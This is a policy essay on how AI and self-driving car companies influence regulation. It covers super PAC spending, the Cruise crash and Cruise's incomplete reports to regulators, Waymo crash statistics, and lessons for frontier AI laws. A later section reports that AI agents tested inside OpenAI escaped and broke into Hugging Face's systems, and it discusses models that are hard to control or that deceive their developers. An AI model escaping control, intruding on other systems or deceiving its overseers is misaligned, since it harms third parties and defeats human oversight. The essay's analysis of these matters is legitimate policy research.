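Both sides had losses, but Leading the Future had more at stake. It finished with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

He may have judged the money too harshly. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of the groups' candidates would probably have lost anyway. Voters were also angry about data centres, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping the Democrats. Graham's opponent called her "Data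 Center Darline", so the AI industry's support may even have hurt her.

People who vote against a data centre may not support safety audits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

### Why a win doesn't prove influence

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

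Fairshake spent $154.5 million and, by White's count, won 84 of 92 races. About half of that money went on candidates who lost. If Fairshake had backed the same 74 favourites and chosen by coin toss in the other 18 races, it would have expected to win 83 (74 + 9), or 90%, only one fewer than it did. Leading the Future used a similar method in the autumn, putting about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats.

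Donors can still benefit from spending on a candidate who is sure to win. The candidate will remember who helped, and may take the donor's call when a bill on state AI laws comes up. The advertisements seldom ask voters to support a position on AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on a commercial that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not refer explicitly to AI. Gober won his primary. He knew who had paid for the commercial, though his voters had not endorsed any particular AI policy.

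Losing doesn't prove a lack of influence either. A legislator who has watched a colleague face millions in hostile advertising may quietly drop a clause, and election results wouldn't show it. To detect that influence, researchers would have to compare how similar legislators voted on the same AI bill, with and without the money, and account for donors preferring people who already agree with them. Congress has held few recorded votes on AI rules, so there is little to compare. The clearest was the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, a month before Leading the Future existed.

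So far, Congress has passed neither a law overriding state AI laws, which is the network's main goal, nor the strong federal law that Public First wants. Each side can claim to have blocked the other, but Congress might have passed neither law even if both groups had stayed out.

### Safety groups turn against Anthropic

Anthropic pays for advocacy of stronger AI rules. Safety researchers counted it as an ally for most of its existence, but many no longer do. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

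*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers make more specific objections, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 and its draft federal bill support the charge that it sought lighter duties for itself. However, some of those requests may also have made the bills more workable, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

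Anthropic replied through a spokesperson that it wants a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

The statement's signatories are as unlikely a coalition as AVIA's members. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears that AI will end humanity, Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Tim Estes, the chairman of Alliance for a Better Future. The statement condemns "self-serving regulation" without giving an example, so Soares can take the phrase to mean rules too weak to stop Anthropic, while Verdon can take it to mean rules that burden everyone except Anthropic. The statement does not call for any law, and it would probably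 have lost half its signatures if it had.

This makes the statement good evidence of a split between Anthropic and many safety groups, but poor evidence about how safe the company is. Many signatories are mathematicians, lawyers or novelists with no inside knowledge of its models. A few have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Still, when Anthropic endorses a bill, legislators should ask safety groups whether they support it too, rather than assume they do.

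### What researchers have found about influence

Elections and open letters are the visible part of lobbying. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry exerts influence in the United States. The experts mostly feared that it would lead to weak regulation or none. The number who mentioned each channel was:

- 15 for agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers work on;
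- 13 for advocacy, which includes lobbying;
- 10 for influence over academic research;
- 9 for managing what information governments receive;
- 7 for the status that companies and their staff enjoy;
- 7 for influence through the media.

These figures count experts, so they don't mean that agenda-setting is twice as powerful as the media. The seventeen experts were chosen for their knowledge of AI policy and may also share assumptions. The interviews took place before any of the AI super PACs existed and before California passed SB 53, so they are now mainly of historical interest, though they remain useful as a list of places to look for influence.

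Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the safety techniques companies develop themselves can both protect the public and keep regulators away. For example, a company that publishes its own tests of a model gives legislators a ready-made voluntary standard, and they may adopt it or decide that no law is needed. SB 53 partly fits this description, since it makes companies follow safety frameworks they write themselves.

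The paper analyses how techniques interact with the law, so it can identify a way to avoid oversight but cannot show how often companies use it or whether they intend to. The argument can also be applied too broadly. If publishing test results and hiding them both weaken regulation, a company has no innocent option. The argument is strongest where one can check whether legislators accepted a company's test in place of a stricter duty they had been considering.

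The most detailed measurements come from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which tested a theory that companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical material nobody else can match. When an American agency plans a rule or wants advice, it usually invites written comments from anyone. Tran and colleagues studied 40 federal requests related to AI, which had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed short comments, mass mailings and some other files, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

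Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other group except private individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a civil society group or a university cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. When they did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

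Trade associations cited about two-thirds more sources than businesses did, and legal sources at more than three times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies state their position and their association supplies the legal case. If so, rivals would have another reason to share an association, since they could split the legal costs.

The study counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with evidence in public comments, but it cannot show that companies lack influence. A citation may be irrelevant, and a company's most valuable information is often about its own models, for which there is nothing to cite. Google's part in Nevada's rules took place largely in drafting meetings, which a count of citations would have missed. The business category also covers every kind of company that commented, so the results are not specific to frontier developers.

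The study also does not track whether the comments changed the final rules. The earlier research it reviews is divided on how much influence comments have. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, of 854 federal rules, found that for about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited, the binding text did not change, and that agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests.

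## Do rules shaped by companies make the technology safer, and can they be corrected?

Whether a rule worked depends on what happened after it took effect and on what officials could do when something went wrong, so knowing who influenced it isn't enough to judge it. The best-documented test of officials' powers over self-driving cars is the crash that brought down Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

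### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver and a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside pulled away from a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the robotaxi's lane and drove off.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next ten seconds from reports that Cruise had commissioned. The robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It reacted about half a second too late, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped again because it detected a slipping wheel, and it never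 recognised that she was there.

Contractors in Arizona who assisted the cars remotely connected within five seconds and saw the car pulling over. By the time Cruise met officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. The table shows what Cruise told each agency, based on Koopman, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), NHTSA's *Consent Order* and sworn statements from employees of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides.

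| Officials | What they first learned from Cruise | When Cruise gave them the rest |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | Not applicable |
| California DMV | A video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October, after another agency had told the DMV about the dragging |
| CPUC | A phone call saying that the car stopped immediately | 19 October, in reply to a formal request for data |
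| NHTSA | The full video, but written reports on 3 and 11 October that left out the dragging | An updated report in early November |

Cruise later said its staff had meant to play the whole video at each meeting and let it "speak for itself". Koopman notes that internet problems contributed to what the DMV missed. But a bad connection can't explain two written reports. Two senior employees had also approved a draft account that omitted the dragging.

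On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

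Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, SFist (2024) reports. Its three penalties were much smaller, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). It paid NHTSA $1.5 million. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

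Because the CPUC declined to order an independent investigation, the fullest public account of what Cruise concealed comes from a law firm that Cruise hired. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains almost nothing about communications between the two companies.

### Which powers made the response possible?

The DMV could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The DMV got that power from the 2012 law that Google had sought, although Google had wanted the law to allow empty cars straight away. Carmakers had opposed the bill over liability. Texas officials would find it harder to act so quickly under their state's lighter rules.

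The federal bills of 2017 could have weakened California's position. The House version would have barred states from regulating the "performance" of automated vehicles, and the DMV's first reason for suspending Cruise was the performance of its cars. Had it become law, Cruise could have challenged that part of the order in court, though the DMV might still have been able to rely on the misrepresentation. General Motors was among the companies that pressed the Senate to pass its own version.

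California didn't always use its powers cautiously. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of Cruise's service less than eight weeks before the crash. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make companies meet safety requirements first, according to the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

NHTSA's crash-reporting order also helped, by making it an offence for Cruise to leave the dragging out of its reports. The order required a written account of events before, during and after a crash. NHTSA then made Cruise report its mileage by zip code, software changes, traffic violations and its own safety benchmarks every 90 days.

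Andrew Miller, a mobility specialist quoted by Harvard Law School, would instead rely on liability, with companies certifying their own cars and paying for any harm they cause. He describes regulation as a "cudgel" against a disruptive industry and attributes Cruise's shutdown to a single incident. Koopman's explanation, that poor disclosure was arguably the main reason, is more convincing.

Liability can be expensive. Bryant Walker Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, describes a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver was relying on Tesla's driver assistance. The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, nearly a hundred times Cruise's three penalties combined. But for years Tesla insisted that it lacked key data about the crash, until an independent expert recovered it from the car. The victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose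 contracts require arbitration. A system that relies on lawsuits still needs a rule requiring companies to keep and hand over evidence.

### Do robotaxis crash less than human drivers?

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies led by Kusano, a Waymo researcher, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a comparison published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurers fund. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives Waymo's latest figures.

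| Comparison | Driverless miles | Who made it | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, 2024 | 7.1 million | Waymo | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury; 55% fewer that police recorded |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo | 88% fewer claims for property damage; 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | Insurers' non-profit | 68% fewer crashes |
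| Company figures, September 2026 | 271 million | Waymo | 82% fewer crashes that caused injury |

IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, that is 64 crashes instead of 203. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025.

Robotaxis are hard to compare with human drivers because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that a human driver might never report, so researchers have to decide which crashes to count. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Insurance claims avoid part of this problem. The claims study also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, and still found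 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

The IIHS result matters most because Waymo didn't produce it. It matches the company's finding that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they operate. The size of the difference varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

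We can learn little from this about other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it has no mileage data, so it can compare only the mix of crashes, not their rates. If intersection crashes fall faster than other kinds, for example, their share of the total shrinks, and we can measure that without knowing how far the cars drove.

Deaths are also too rare to compare. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on US roads, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in three or four deaths. The death rate on city streets also differs from the national average.

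These studies can't show whether a state's rules made the cars safer. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger in Phoenix, under Arizona's light rules, than in San Francisco, under California's strict ones, but the streets and the human drivers also differ, so this isn't evidence that light rules are safer. A permit system may improve safety mainly by removing a company like Cruise, and a study of Waymo can't measure that benefit.

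### Did the failure of the 2017 bills cost lives?

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer discuss the failure of the federal driverless-car bills alongside the more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but say that introducing driverless cars sooner and more widely would have saved many lives.

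A rough calculation, using invented and generous assumptions, suggests how many lives the bills could have saved. Suppose they had put 100,000 robotaxis on the road at the start of 2018, each driving 50,000 miles a year. Human drivers covering the same 5 billion miles would have caused about 62 deaths a year at the national rate. If the robotaxis had prevented 80% of those deaths, they would have saved about 50 people a year, or 350 over seven years, which is a little over 0.1% of the 278,000.

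Even 350 is probably too high. No company had 100,000 robotaxis to deploy in 2018, and that March an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Frazier and Thierer write that there was already clear evidence in 2017 that the cars were safer, but the Waymo studies above came years later. The bills' failure also didn't keep the cars off the road everywhere, since Arizona allowed them and Waymo didn't need the higher exemption limits for cars with steering wheels and pedals.

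A national law might have attracted investment sooner, and companies would have learned faster from larger fleets. The argument that delay causes deaths will also become stronger as the industry grows. If robotaxis could drive a tenth of all American miles and prevent 80% of the deaths on those miles, each year of delay would result in about 3,200 more deaths. Bad rules could eventually do that much harm by keeping safe cars off the road, but the 2017 bills are a poor example of this.

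### What officials have corrected since

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes for three years, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The agency later extended the requirement by amending the order. Ballard Spahr (2023) notes that the 2023 version included some changes the industry had originally sought. Late in 2024, Reuters reported that Tesla opposed the programme and that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams wanted to scrap it. Consumer Reports (2025) urged the new administration to keep and improve it.

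The administration kept the order but loosened it. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer have to file an update on the tenth day. Under this version, Cruise could have waited until at least 7 October to report its crash. A company also no longer has to report that another vehicle hit its driverless car if the damage was under $1,000 and there were no serious consequences. The number of reports may therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if the cars drove no better.

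NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Mondaq reports that the agency will consider requiring companies to state their fleet size and mileage, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

California has corrected a gap in its traffic law that left police with no one to ticket when a driverless car broke the rules. A 2024 law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a notice to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can consider it when deciding whether a company should keep its permit. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct them away. The DMV's April 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet or service area without suspending the whole permit.

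Other corrections concern how self-driving cars behave around emergency crews. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry in July about a "clear pattern" of interference, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) also reports that the agency planned to meet with developers to look for solutions. NHTSA had no specific rule on such interference to enforce.

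According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would require standard emergency procedures, a 24-hour hotline, and a way for officials to close an area to driverless cars electronically. Waymo supports the bill and already does much of what it would require. The bill would therefore cost Waymo little, while newer competitors such as Zoox would have to match Waymo's practices. San Francisco's mayor and fire chief, who are not in the robotaxi business, also support the bill.

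Companies don't always learn from each other's failures. After the Cruise crash, Smith assumed that every developer would redesign its cars to detect a person underneath. Waymo's cars have since killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that made him doubt that assumption. In December 2024 a federal advisory committee warned that driverless cars struggled at intersections where the signals had failed. A year later a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, Waymo's remote staff couldn't keep up with requests for help, and its cars added to the gridlock.

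### What the AI laws have produced so far

The frontier AI laws have a much shorter record. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its clearest result is the safety frameworks that developers must publish. These frameworks vary in quality, and xAI's complies despite being brief.

An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a framework that a company wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rule can leave it ambiguous, then clarify it by publishing a new version, which could be stricter or weaker.

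The public can't yet tell how well incident reporting works, because developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. The law also sets a high bar for what counts. A loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury, so a cyberattack by an AI agent that hurt nobody might never appear in the summary. NHTSA's order, by contrast, covers even a driverless car that hits a post, so vehicle regulators can learn from hundreds of small failures before a large one.

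The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine developers until August 2026. Companies send their safety frameworks and incident reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish most of the details. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

So far, companies have published documents when these laws required them. It is much harder to measure whether the documents prevent harm, because AI models have no equivalent of crashes per million miles.

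### How to use companies' knowledge and limit their control

Officials will keep needing information that only companies have. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to get it without letting the companies decide the result.

Mandatory disclosure makes a company reveal facts so that officials, competitors or injured people can act on them, but the company still chooses what to say. Cruise omitted facts from its account to the DMV, which learned what had happened from another agency. The penalty for a false report and the DMV's power to stop the cars were both useful. Fewer outsiders witness the events described in a confidential report about an AI model, so whistleblower protection, which SB 53 includes, may matter more for AI than for cars.

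An expiry date forces legislators or officials to review a rule once they know more. But it also gives companies another chance to weaken the rule, and a duty that nobody renews disappears. NHTSA's crash-reporting order remained in force past its original end date, but the agency made concessions to the industry in the process. The effect also depends on which part of a law expires. Companies that want to renew an expired ban on state rules must bargain for it, as the five senators intended with the AV START Act, whereas the bargaining to restore a safety duty falls to the public, which is much harder to organise.

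A legislature can also let an agency update the rules. Callander, who describes regulation as a race between learning and industry power, suggests creating a new agency for AI, or at least clearly choosing an existing one, so that companies can't shop around for the friendliest regulator. An agency has some protection from political pressure because changing its powers usually takes a new statute, but Callander acknowledges that the industry might capture it.

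NHTSA's record suggests that an agency can be too short of staff to write rules even if industry hasn't captured it. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 it had finished six, all late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. New York's new AI office will be a better test of Callander's proposal, because it has broad power to write rules and only one technology to follow.

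Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose licensed private regulators. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these companies. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed. This could attract technical staff whom a government can't afford. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from a company that it would regulate.)

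The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Sellers of financial products paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, so the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid makes a large difference. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a trial in which some plants were instead randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. Measuring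 smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but the lesson about payment probably carries over. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both leave developers to hire their own auditors.

Callander's other idea is to keep economic power from turning into political power. The government could split the sources of political influence, such as money and jobs, among different companies, for example by separating the firms that train models from those that build products with them. The companies could still grow large, but they would have different interests and might give officials useful information about each other. There is some evidence for this in the self-driving industry, where Uber and Waymo have each explained to legislators what is wrong with the other's proposals.

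Legislators would have to overcome the industry's opposition to divide it, and the separate companies could still lobby together, as rivals do through AVIA. No country has tried such a split with AI. The closest American precedent is from 1933, when Congress separated ordinary banks from investment banks, mainly to protect depositors. The separation lasted for decades, but regulators gradually relaxed it, and Congress repealed its central provisions in 1999 after years of lobbying by the banks.

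## How far does the self-driving record apply to transformative AI?

Most of the evidence on whether officials can correct a rule that companies helped to write comes from vehicle regulation. AI models differ from cars in several ways, some of which make such a rule easier to correct and others harder.

### Learning from accidents

When a robotaxi hits somebody, the crash happens in one place, usually in front of witnesses, and officials can count it. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco each injured or killed one person, and officials responded to both. Robotaxis have also had enough minor crashes for researchers to compare them with human drivers.

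The gravest harms that people fear from AI may be rare, worldwide or impossible to undo. Suppose a way of running powerful models is either safe or carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and an official thinks the two equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should still put the chance that it is dangerous at 45%, because even a dangerous method has an 82% chance of causing no catastrophe in that time.

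Smaller incidents can be more informative, but only if outsiders can study them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Federal investigators had their own authority to reconstruct what Uber's car had done in the Tempe crash, but the researchers who studied the OpenAI incident, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, needed the company's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their study to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

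All this weakens the case for passing a modest first law and improving it after accidents, but it leaves open what legislators should write instead. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*: acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They see California's SB 53 as a way to address this dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence for later laws.

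In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) worry more about governments acting on bad predictions. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, for example, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. They propose that governments hire experts and secure access to information now, and leave most of the detailed rules until later.

### One city at a time

Waymo has to open its service place by place. In September 2026 it was gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. A fault can therefore show up in one city before the cars reach the next, and California could suspend Cruise without waiting for any other state.

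A developer can release a new model in every country it serves on the same day, and if it publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back. Cruise, by contrast, could recall its 950 cars. Officials therefore have more reason to examine a model before release than a robotaxi before its first ride. A single state is also less able to contain a mistake, but a large state has more power over distant companies because its sales laws apply to developers wherever they are based.

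Hadfield's proposed registry would give governments something closer to California's driving permit. Developers would confidentially disclose each advanced model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, perhaps automatically each time they used it, so officials could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. But the duty to register would fall on developers that want to deploy a model in the country, so it might not cover a model that only its developer uses.

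### Models that never leave the company

Unlike a driverless car locked in a garage, an AI model can cause harm while only the company that built it has access. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that employees often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Companies use such models to build the next ones, so decisions that outsiders can't see affect what the public gets later.

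Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell. More than two dozen sources described internal debates in which many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In tests, researchers had found the models difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

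If companies kept their best models to themselves, rules that begin at release would miss the most powerful systems. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. But the law also covers some internal use. A large developer must explain its precautions before it uses a frontier model extensively within the company, and must consider whether the model could evade oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most cases the legal term "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

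Kwon and Casper are less reassured, because SB 53 doesn't define "extensively" and no independent party verifies what companies tell the state. A company can also change an internal model between its quarterly summaries to the state.

In an early test of the law, a state emergency official said at a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. A loss of control must be reported only if somebody is hurt, but a model's deception of its developer can be reportable without an injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

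Lobbying probably contributed to this gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists two further concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and they dropped the requirement that companies publish assessments of internal models. Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, though he has an interest in saying so.

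*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California, eleven days after the hearing, to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That conduct includes what had just happened to Hugging Face, but not a model deceiving its own developer without attacking anyone else. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

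Laws on self-driving cars offer little help in regulating how AI companies use their models internally, because even Google's earliest self-driving tests took place on public roads. The FRONTIER Act goes further than those laws by letting federal officials suspend a model's internal use.

### Rich newcomers without a regulator

Self-driving cars entered an industry that already had a federal regulator and large companies with businesses to protect. When General Motors proposed clauses that favored itself, Ford, Waymo and others had the money and motive to tell legislators what was wrong with those clauses.

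Frontier AI had no dedicated regulator, and the people whose work it may replace are spread across many professions. Legislators may therefore hear less about the flaws in a developer's proposal, although rival developers and safety groups will point out some of them. Independent expertise is also scarce. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

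OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers that have become two of the world's most valuable companies. Google was also a rich newcomer when it approached Nevada about self-driving cars in 2011, but it could have abandoned the cars and still been a very large company. OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their money from their models, so they have more reason than Google had to fight a rule that could block a model.

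In Callander and Li's model of lobbying, an incumbent never recommends a harmful product, because it has an existing business to protect. A frontier developer also has a business to protect, but may lose it to a rival if it holds back a new model. Regulators should therefore not count on an incumbent's caution.

### Companies that warn about their own product

General Motors' 2017 warning about unsafe self-driving cars was an argument for limits on other companies, whereas some AI developers warn about their own work. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead as writing that the speed of development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's Sam Altman has publicly promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

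These warnings should make strict rules easier to pass than they were for self-driving cars, because a company's warning about its own product is usually more believable than its praise. But a warning can also help the company. A leading developer might welcome a limit that preserved its lead, or hope that worried legislators would ask it for advice.

A better sign of sincerity is whether the company asks for burdensome duties on itself. OpenAI's request on SB 53 partly meets that test, since it would apply to OpenAI's unreleased models. But the company was already rewriting its internal safety rules because of the incident, so the new duty might have added little to its burden.

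### Years between milestones, months between models

According to Waymo, Google's self-driving project began in 2009 and gave its first fully autonomous ride on public roads in 2015, carrying a blind passenger in a car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Five years later, Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix (Waymo 2020). Anthropic, by contrast, announced Mythos in April 2026 and had Fable 5 on the market by June.

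Self-driving laws came well before the product. Nevada passed its law nine years before the public in Phoenix could hail a driverless car. California passed the first state law on frontier models almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when the industry already had customers and money.

Slow rulemaking is also a bigger problem for AI than for driverless cars. California took about five and a half years to get from its 2012 statute on driverless cars to final rules. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would increase more than 2,000-fold in five and a half years. Even if it only doubled each year, it would increase about 45-fold.

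Winter and Bullock warn that governments need years to recruit experts and arrange secure testing, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably start too late. They also expect rules to be hard to change once in place. The power to update the rules therefore matters more for AI than it did for cars.

### Electricity and cryptocurrency

Electricity was another new technology whose dangers companies used against their rivals. After overhead wires killed people in New York in the late 1880s, Thomas Edison, who had built his business on direct current, called for a ban on the alternating current that his competitors sold. High-voltage wires of either kind could kill, and the city had a more useful remedy in burying them, which Edison opposed. Gas companies, which were losing customers to electric light, also encouraged the public's fears. Alternating current won anyway.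 Fire insurers had already published wiring standards in 1881 and charged less to insure buildings that met them. Edison's campaign supports the lesson from Michigan that a company may use safety to attack a rival, and the wiring standards suggest that insurers can write good rules when neither companies nor officials do. But insurers could set prices because fires were common, so electricity is no better than cars as a guide to rare catastrophes.

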